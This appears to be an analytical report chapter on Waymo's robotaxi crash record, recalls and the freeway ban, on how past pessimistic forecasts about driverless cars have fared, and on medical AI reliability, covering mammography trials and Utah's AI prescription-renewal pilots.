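Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The table does not support Koopman and Widen's worry that robotaxis could be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers, at least for crashes that injure someone. But Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much smaller for rear-end crashes than for other types. The table does not show who was at fault. If other drivers caused most of these crashes, better software may not prevent many of them, since even a perfect driver can be hit while waiting at a red light.

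### What the record can show about deaths

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. At the end of 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a 92% reduction, which implies 3 crashes instead of 38. By March 2026, the difference was 47 crashes, or 94%, which implies 3 instead of 50. The June figure of 95% is consistent with 3 instead of about 61.

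The improvement from 92% to 95% therefore probably reflects the same three crashes spread over more miles. Because the count is so small, the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 86% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so at most three of these crashes were fatal. At the national rate for the first half of 2026, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. This is too little data to conclude that the cars kill fewer people. Even with no deaths at all, the rule of three would put the upper limit on Waymo's death rate at 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national rate.

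Waymo should have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A fleet that causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need about 600 million miles. Waymo would reach that in early 2028 at 4 million miles a week, or sooner if it keeps growing.

Injury data offer some indirect evidence about deaths in the meantime. Waymo's advantage over human drivers grows with crash severity, from 82% for all injuries to 95% for serious ones. It would shrink if the cars were good only at avoiding minor crashes, so a high death rate on city streets is unlikely. The data are much weaker evidence about freeways, because the human benchmark leaves them out.

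### School buses and floodwater

While Waymo's cars were building this record, they repeatedly failed in a few specific situations, including around stopped school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations by Waymo vehicles recorded by schools in Austin and six reported by schools in Atlanta. Waymo finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall in December. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes how, almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation.

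The fix did not end the problem, even though the situation is easy to describe and the rule is simple. It may still have made violations less frequent, since the period after it was much longer than the part of the school year before it, and the fleet was growing. Waymo also says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. In at least one case, in Austin in January, the car sent a request to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer.

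NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused a different kind of failure. The cars could cross junctions where the lights were out, but they ended up queuing for remote staff. The failures in the April 2026 floods were closer to the school-bus problem. On April 4, an empty car got stuck in high water, Traffic Technology Today reports. On April 20, another detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove into it.

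Waymo changed its operations that day and recalled the whole fleet soon afterwards. As a temporary measure, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. A company can make these changes much faster than it can teach a car to judge the depth of water. They protect people in the meantime, but they also prevent some trips the cars could have completed safely.

### Closed freeway lanes

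Waymo had the most trouble with freeway construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the spring dates, and Rivers describes the later filing.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
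| May 18 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, seven cars | Restricted freeway driving again, changed the software and recalled 3,871 cars |
| October 1 to November 6 | Entered closed lanes, eight times | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Entered closed lanes, three times | Stopped all freeway driving and recalled 4,488 cars |

The June recall identified two possible causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone. It also gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car could treat the gap between two cones as the safer option. Waymo's fix improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. It also allowed remote staff to do more if a car entered one anyway.

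Waymo said in its filing that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25, while news outlets reported a gradual return of freeway rides in late July. Both dates may be right if the cars first drove on freeways without paying passengers, but Waymo did not say in the filing whether they did.

The date of the last incident matters more, because it determines whether the November 6 update failed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three cars entered a closed section of US 101 on November 5 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). But in the recall filing, quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), Waymo reported that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after the update. Rivers dates that incident to November 9. The agency may have given the wrong date, or there may have been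 two incidents with three cars each. The filing is good evidence that the update did not solve the problem, because Waymo had no reason to invent a failure after its own fix.

Reports also differ on how many cars the November recalls covered. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, but that is the number from the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver. The November recalls also included sixth-generation cars, so 4,488 is almost certainly correct.

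On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

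Waymo's second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that in one case, a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver would usually assume that an officer hidden from view was still there. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, two weeks before it filed the recall.

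### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Entries into closed freeway lanes are too rare to have much effect on an average injury crash rate. From October 1 to November 9, Waymo's fleet drove about 23 million miles and made 11 such entries. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 90 injury crashes at the rate in Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have had about 16. If all 11 entries had injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen to 27, still 70% below the human figure.

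A failure rate per mile is therefore almost useless for judging how well the cars handle closed lanes. We would need to know how many closed lanes they encountered, which Waymo has not published. If they encountered 220, they failed at 5% of them, which is little more than one nine of reliability (90%). On city streets, the same cars go about 1.4 million miles between injury crashes, or about six nines of reliability per mile.

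We also don't know how often people make these mistakes. Five human drivers illegally passed the same school bus as Waymo's car in Austin, and people drive into construction zones too. Waymo's cars could be no worse than the average human driver in both situations. But Waymo's cars run the same software, which drove seven of them into closed lanes on May 18.

One update reaches every car, but freeway lane closures vary. Waymo's cars missed signs at a ramp in Phoenix and drove between cones in the Bay Area, and a fix for one failure may not prevent the other. These failures fit the long-tail model but do not prove it. Waymo may simply have tested its updates badly, and the public filings don't contain enough detail to tell.

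California stopped Waymo's freeway driving, which the crash comparison does not cover, but let its service continue on city streets, where the comparison is strongest. In effect, the state applied Koopman and Widen's earlier argument that a good overall record should not excuse a specific dangerous behaviour.

Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused a collision or injury, but 11 incidents are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If one entry into a closed lane in 20 led to a collision, there would still be a 57% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries. At the autumn's rate of about 100 entries a year, the fleet would then have about five such collisions a year, some of them possibly with road workers.

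## Whether pessimism about driverless cars went too far

In the autumn of 2022, much of the press gave up on driverless cars. *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022) reported an emerging expert consensus that the $100 billion invested in the industry had "mostly taken us in circles". Eight days later, *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022), in Fortune, was similarly pessimistic. Cruise had 100 robotaxis in San Francisco at the time, according to The Conversation's *We were told we’d be riding in self-driving cars by now*.

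California suspended only Cruise's permits in October 2023, but pessimism about the whole industry grew. Naked Capitalism's *Self-driving cars hit the wall* (2023) summarised a Guardian article by the transport writer Christian Wolmar, who saw an industry "increasingly in reverse gear". The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated", since the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Waymo's cars kept driving, and three years after the suspension there were about 4,500 of them in 15 metropolitan areas.

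Some pessimists were more careful. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050 (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*). Koopman, who had worked on the Carnegie Mellon project behind the 1995 drive to San Diego, estimated in testimony to Congress in July 2023 that the industry had since spent perhaps $100 billion on the last 2% of the driving. Karpathy gave his view to Patel in October 2025, when Waymo was already carrying passengers in five cities.

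These people were answering different questions. A self-driving car can be safer than human drivers where it operates, or carry passengers with no driver aboard, and still be unable to operate in many cities, make money or drive anywhere in any conditions.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Question | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Brooks | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | No driver aboard | Failed in 2024, unless remote help disqualifies Waymo |
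| January 2018 | Brooks | Not in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Many cities | Almost certain to hold |
| January 2018 | Brooks | Not on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York, before 2035 | Any conditions | Open |
| October 2022 | Businessweek | "Going nowhere" | Not specified | No date |
| January 2023 | Brooks | "Decades away from profitability" | Profit | Open |
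| July 2023 | Koopman | 5 years, or perhaps 25, to mature | Safety at scale | Open, and fails only if the cars mature before July 2028 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | Deployments "pretty minimal" and "not economical" | Many cities, profit | Held |

Brooks mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so a later date makes for a bolder prediction. The 2032 prediction was his boldest about taxis.

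### Safety and the empty driver's seat

Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that there was "no evidence yet" that automated driving would reduce road deaths, and that nobody really knew how safe driverless cars would be. That was fair at the time. Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes now shows how safe its cars are on the city streets where it operates, but not on freeways, and the fleet still has not driven far enough to show a reduction in deaths. Koopman had not predicted that the cars would be dangerous, so this record makes his statement out of date but does not refute it.

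Brooks made a prediction that the record contradicts. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had not expected before 2032, but he did not mark himself as too pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that he created a "hemming and hawing" category for achievements that seem to have arrived but still depend on people behind the scenes.

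Brooks has seen why driverless cars need remote assistants. In November 2025, an empty Waymo car tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while a nine-foot load stuck out of the back. The car didn't seem to have detected the driver handling the load, so Brooks walked toward it until it backed up. It tried twice more before turning around, and he inferred that a remote assistant had redirected it.

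Brooks has not applied his standard consistently. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services with remote staff towards his 50-city prediction. By that rule, his 2032 prediction failed eight years early. He can still object that Waymo chooses the pick-up point and rarely drops him right at his house, but this differs only slightly from the service he described.

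Brooks also repeats a common belief that the cars need human help "every few miles". California counted one stop with remote help about every 200 miles, but that leaves out requests that don't stop the car. Waymo has 70 agents on duty around the clock, and its cars drive four million miles a week. If requests came every three miles, each agent would get one every 32 seconds on average. Agents could hardly keep up with that, so the true interval is probably longer.

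### Growth in cities and rides

At the start of 2026, Waymo operated in five US cities and had promised five more that year. Brooks reasoned that it would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove his 50-city prediction wrong. Waymo in fact added ten, reaching its fifteenth with Las Vegas on September 14, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), an analysis by a former Waymo engineer. It would still have to more than triple its cities in 2027. (Counting by city instead of metropolitan area would help Waymo a little, because some of the 100 biggest cities are suburbs of others.)

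The expansion is harder to reconcile with another pessimistic argument. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, the blogger strangecosmos suspected that Waymo's engineers tailor the software to every street and block, and that this would make wide expansion impractical. Tripling the number of cities in nine months is good evidence that wide expansion is practical, although Waymo has not disclosed how much work each city took. In October, Waymo also announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

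Waymo's rides have grown much more slowly than its service area. The company announced half a million paid rides a week in March 2026 and was still reporting "over half a million" on November 17, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*. It was aiming for one million a week by the end of the year, according to Parameter's *Waymo deploys next-gen robotaxis as company targets one million weekly rides*. In October, FutureSearch put the chance of reaching that target at about one in ten.

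The slowdown was visible in California, which provided roughly three-quarters of Waymo's rides. Hubbard found that rides there fell 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026. July and August were weak, and the dip coincided with the pause in freeway driving. Rides then reached a record 1.53 million in September, 50% more than a year earlier. That growth was fast by most standards but slower than in 2025, when Waymo's national total more than tripled (Waymo, 2026).

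Waymo's fleet also remains tiny. It drives about four million miles a week, roughly one mile for every 16,000 that Americans drive, so Karpathy's "pretty minimal" was a fair description in 2025 and still is. A shortage of cars does not explain this. As strangecosmos points out, in 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, about 18 times as many vehicles as it has now.

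### Why robotaxis still lose money

Karpathy thought Waymo had so few cars because they were "not economical". Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results only as part of a segment called Other Bets. That segment took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). It had lost $1.43 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026).

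Waymo could have losses of this size without losing money on each ride. FutureSearch estimates that it collects roughly $130 million in fares a quarter, or about $20 a ride. In California, the average ride was 4.25 miles in the third quarter, but 47.9% of all miles had no rider aboard, so each ride required about 8.2 miles of driving. FutureSearch cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Waymo's cars cost about $1.40 a mile. If that applies to every mile driven, a ride costs about $11, which leaves about $9 for everything else. These are outside estimates and may omit some costs, but they suggest that Waymo loses money mainly because it spends far more on development and expansion than its current rides can fund.

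Suppose Waymo accounts for $1 billion of the quarterly loss. At $9 a ride, it would need about nine million rides a week to break even, 18 times as many as now. If other spending stayed the same, Waymo would get there in early 2031 if rides doubled every year, or around the end of 2033 at September's 50% growth rate in California. Either date would make Brooks too pessimistic. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* quotes him as saying in January 2023 that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability", which implies 2043 at the earliest. But he could still be right if rides stop growing, or if each new city keeps adding to Waymo's spending.

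Brooks now expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis become profitable. The numbers so far don't support this. At about 6 cents a mile, Waymo's remote agents add only 50 cents to the cost of a ride. Empty driving matters more. The share of California miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in a single quarter, which adds about $1.30 to the cost of each ride at $1.40 a mile. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may be positioning cars for new areas, or that the freeway pause left them badly distributed. The last two would be temporary. (Agents' wages are not the whole cost of human help, of course. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.)

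Cheaper cars should help. FutureSearch estimates that each of Waymo's equipped Jaguars costs $150,000 to $200,000, and cites a calculation that a $125,000 robotaxi making 30 trips a day would pay for itself in a year. Waymo's cars make about 20 trips a day, so by the same calculation a $175,000 Jaguar would take about two years. The base vehicle for Waymo's newer model, the Ojai, costs about $32,000, and FutureSearch calculates that it would pay for itself in three or four months. That is too optimistic, because the $32,000 does not include the sensors and computers that Waymo adds. The base vehicles also come from China, and FutureSearch estimates a one-in-three chance that the US government will restrict imports of them before July 2027.

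### Driving anywhere in any conditions

No company has a car that can drive everywhere, so the pessimists have been right so far. Karpathy defined the goal as self-driving "at scale", when people no longer need a driver's licence, and told Patel that it was not near. Waymo's staff are cautious too. In interviews that strangecosmos quotes, Dolgov avoided predicting when a car would be able to drive everywhere, and the engineer Vincent Vanhoucke said he did not know whether robotaxis would do most of America's driving in his lifetime.

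Waymo is still widening its operating domain. In January 2026, Brooks noted that the company had not said when it might serve cities with heavy snow. It has since opened in Denver, where the coming winter will be a much harder test than its older markets. It is expanding more slowly abroad. In February, Waymo said that it was "no longer proving a concept" and planned to open in London and Tokyo that year. In October, its London test cars still carried a specialist, and FutureSearch's central forecast for the first paid driverless ride there was February 2028.

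### A slow tail or a fixed barrier

The pessimists of 2022 and 2023 had good reasons to doubt the companies' timelines, but many mistook slow progress for none. When Businessweek announced that the cars were going nowhere, Waymo had been selling driverless rides near Phoenix for two years, and the average distance between human takeovers had risen severalfold since 2017. Steady gains in reliability, such as from 99.9% to 99.99%, can easily look like no progress, especially when stalled robotaxis are in the news. Waymo's rate of injury crashes stayed 82% below that of human drivers as it added cars and cities, but its record should have worsened if rare situations had formed a fixed barrier.

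Waymo, however, may have avoided much of the problem of surprises without solving it. Koopman told Congress that self-driving software was good at what it had been taught and bad at surprises, and that developers might never be able to teach it enough. Waymo reduces the number of surprises by choosing where its cars drive, and its staff help with many of the rest. Even so, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. FutureSearch concluded in October 2026 that 200 million driverless miles had settled "the technology question", but less than four weeks later California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

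The crash record is consistent with both accounts, because it measures the combined effect of the cars, the restrictions and the remote staff. The rate of remote help should eventually show which account is right. If the software is gradually learning to handle rare situations, the cars should stop for help less often per mile, even as Waymo enters new areas. California's rate was flat in mid-2026, which gives the pessimists some support, but two quarters are too few to show a trend that might take years.

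So far, the pessimists have been wrong about whether a driverless taxi service could work and spread, but right about how hard it would be to make one profitable or able to drive anywhere. Their predictions of "going nowhere" and "a long, cold winter" had no dates, so nobody can properly judge their accuracy. They described the industry's finances fairly well, since Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors all pulled back, but poorly predicted what Waymo would do next.

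Koopman's forecast of 5 to 25 years is nearly as hard to judge. He also said the technology might need a breakthrough "that will happen who knows when", so no date could prove him too optimistic. His forecast would prove too pessimistic if driverless cars matured before July 2028, but he described maturity only as being safe and reliable at scale. People could disagree about whether a fleet that has to stay off California's freeways meets that description.

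## Medical AI and the clinician who still signs off

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

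Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 of them in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, and the American College of Radiology expected the national supply to grow by 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Fortune reports that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a shortage of 600 imaging workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are technicians, so the shortage is weak evidence of demand for radiologists.

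Radiologists use AI. One at the Mayo Clinic helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

In May 2025, Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The narrower forecast is more plausible, but it would not have justified his advice, because radiologists also perform procedures and discuss cases with other doctors. Even for image analysis, a system that is very accurate on average can still be a poor replacement for a radiologist.

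### Screening 10,000 people for a rare disease

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for a disease that one in 200 of them has. The test detects 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Have the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Test clears them | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
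| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The test is right about 98% of the time, but four out of five of its alarms are false, and it wrongly clears five sick people. A program that called everyone healthy would be right 99.5% of the time without detecting anyone who is sick.

About one in 1,950 of the people the test clears has the disease, compared with one in 200 of those tested. The test therefore cut the risk about tenfold, which adds only one nine of reliability, even though more than 99.9% of the people it clears are healthy. Raising its specificity to 99.8% would cut the false alarms to about 20 but still leave five missed cases. The hospital could find more of the sick people by lowering the level of suspicion that triggers an alarm, but it would also get more false alarms.

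Checking the 199 false alarms would take a radiologist 33 hours, at ten minutes each. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection tools can slow radiology down because doctors have to sort the true detections from the false ones.

### Accuracy outside the development setting

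A hospital also can't assume that a test will be as accurate on its own patients as it was on the developer's. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had done well on good photographs, but when Google tried it in Thai clinics, nurses often had to take photographs in poor light, and the system rejected many of them as unusable. Those patients then had to see a specialist elsewhere.

Epic, a medical records company, sold hospitals a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's patients and found that it missed most sepsis cases while raising many false alarms.

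Both systems are several years old, and AI for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) has performed better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites two studies in which screening with AI support detected 17% and 18% more cancers. The first also found 32% fewer false positives with AI. Neither study assigned women to AI at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the improvement.

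### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial in Sweden provides stronger evidence. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026. About 106,000 women in a public screening program had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and also helped them interpret the images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

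| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women was less conclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

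The benefit to patients is harder to measure than the number of cancers found. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers that screening caught. The rest are interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the table implies that interval cancers fell only from about 1.8 to 1.6 per 1,000, a 12% drop that was not statistically significant.

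Most of the extra cancers would thus not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Doctors may have found them early enough to help the patients, or some may never have caused harm. The European panel favours the first explanation because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

In both groups, about one woman in 600 had an interval cancer, far above the rough threshold of one uncaught error in 50,000 scans based on the earlier guesses about costs. Some of those cancers may have been impossible to see at the time, but the comparison suggests that hospitals judge AI against existing care rather than a threshold that assumes a perfect checker.

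A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results support replacing the second radiologist for most women, but not the first. If one of the two radiologists must always read each mammogram, AI can cut the reading by only about half, and the trial's 44% reduction is already close to that. To cut much more, a hospital would have to let the AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist.

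*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a commercial system on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. If a clinic had let the newer version clear every mammogram with a lower score, it would have missed 6.5% of those cancers. That is about half the share it would have missed with the older version, a gain of about 0.3 of a nine.

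The AI gave its highest score to about 45% of interval cancers both before and after the update. A radiologist who took a second look at those mammograms might have caught some of the cancers, which could outweigh the 6.5% lost. Nobody can tell from old mammograms alone, because the radiologist might have seen nothing despite the high score.

### Systems that act alone

Regulators have let a few medical systems work without a clinician checking each result, mostly on very narrow tasks. In the United States, an AI can screen adults with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist looking at the photographs. It looks for one disease and either refers the patient to a specialist, recommends another screening later, or rejects the photographs as too poor to judge. In Europe, Oxipit sells a system that reports chest X-rays by itself only when it is highly confident that they are normal, and leaves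 the rest to radiologists.

Before handing X-ray screening over to an AI system, a hospital should check what share of abnormal X-rays the system clears by mistake. Most people the system clears will be healthy simply because most people screened are healthy.

Utah has gone further by letting AI prescribe medicines. Doctronic's chatbot began renewing prescriptions there in January 2026. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the chatbot checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor, according to the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

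In September, Nolla Health launched an app in Utah that can issue a patient's first prescription for an acne treatment, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The two pilots have similar stages.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals only | First prescriptions and refills |
| Medicines | A list of 192, with no controlled drugs | Acne treatments applied to the skin, but not for severe acne |
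| A doctor approves each prescription beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

A new prescription takes more judgement than a renewal, but the wrong acne cream is unlikely to do serious harm. Nolla's app can choose only pre-approved treatments, and in the second stage a doctor reviews its prescriptions every day, soon enough to correct many mistakes. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can be dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

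A third company, Legion Health, may use AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. Its system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### What the Utah results can show

Doctronic's chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is generous because one approval was enough and the doctors worked for Doctronic.

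State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that the doctors agreed with the chatbot as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but if two competent doctors disagree in about 9% of cases, a tester cannot use one doctor's opinion to detect a failure rate of one in 1,000. A benchmark with wrong answers in its key has the same problem. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the board that agreement rates alone do not show that the chatbot is safe to use independently.

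Counting serious errors would be more useful, but the pilot's first stage is too small for that. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a serious error would show only that the rate is probably below 1.2%. If the chatbot made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, it would have a 78% chance of making none with the first 250. Including the next 1,000 patients lowers that chance to 29%.

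The second stage may be weaker than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will review only 10% of cases in that stage. For 1,000 patients, that would mean about 100 reviews. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

Doctronic's doctors judged 31% of the chatbot's referrals to be overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would save doctors' time, but the retuned chatbot would differ slightly from the one they had tested.

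After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a doctor was still authorising every renewal, so this record reflects the chatbot and the doctor together.

### What the chatbot cannot see

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state declined because a doctor was reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Doctors will review every renewal only until the pilot's first stage ends.

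In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepted part of the criticism. The pharmacy database records which medicines a patient has received, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure or a doctor's reason for stopping a drug. A patient may not mention new kidney disease, or may not know that it matters. The office proposed removing a heart-rhythm drug from the list. For blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, regular doctor visits and up-to-date laboratory results.

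The memorandum argues elsewhere that the list is fairly safe because it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the office wanted laboratory tests for several drugs on the list, so the original limits were evidently not strict enough.

The office decided not to require access to full medical records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and such a rule could exclude many of the people who would benefit most. The office also noted that doctors often approve renewals with little review, and that Utah's pharmacists can already issue emergency refills without asking the prescriber. The human standard for comparison is therefore less thorough than a careful appointment. But a pharmacist may know the patient, and the office conceded that these comparisons are not a complete defence.

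Delaying deployment can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. These figures show how large the problem is, but they can't be used to estimate how many deaths the chatbot would prevent, because the pilot has not yet produced solid evidence that it helps.

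How well a medical chatbot works depends partly on the person using it. In a controlled study, University of Oxford researchers gave members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots usually identified a relevant condition when given the same descriptions directly. People using the chatbots did much worse, and no better than people who used other sources. They often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the answers.

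Today's chatbots are newer than those and may ask better questions. Doctronic's also follows a fixed set of questions, which should reduce omissions. But tests that start from a complete written case, such as a medical exam, don't measure these omissions. The company's main published evidence compares diagnoses using records from 500 telehealth consultations and doesn't test renewals. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

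### Liability, payment and workflow

Legal liability, as well as reliability, may explain why clinicians still sign off on AI's work. American courts have not settled who is responsible for an AI's medical errors, mostly because few such cases have reached them, according to Michelle Mello, a professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. A hospital may therefore want a doctor's signature even when the doctor's review does little to improve accuracy.

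Liability also affects how reliable a company needs its system to be. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Suppose a doctor's review costs $20 and a serious error does $1 million of harm. The review is worth its cost to society unless fewer than one prescription renewal in 50,000 would result in such an error. A company that owed only $200 per error would save money by dropping the review once the error rate fell below one in ten. Utah's AI office wanted the malpractice waiver removed and the cap lifted for the pilot, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

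A lack of insurance payment for AI seems a poor explanation for keeping radiologists in charge. At $571,000 for 2,000 hours a year, a radiologist's time costs about $285 an hour, so the Mayo Clinic's kidney tool saves roughly $70 to $140 per image even if no insurer pays for it. Radiologists' high pay also gives hospitals a strong reason to remove them if they safely can. Payment could still delay tools that find more disease without saving time, because one organisation may pay for the software while another benefits.

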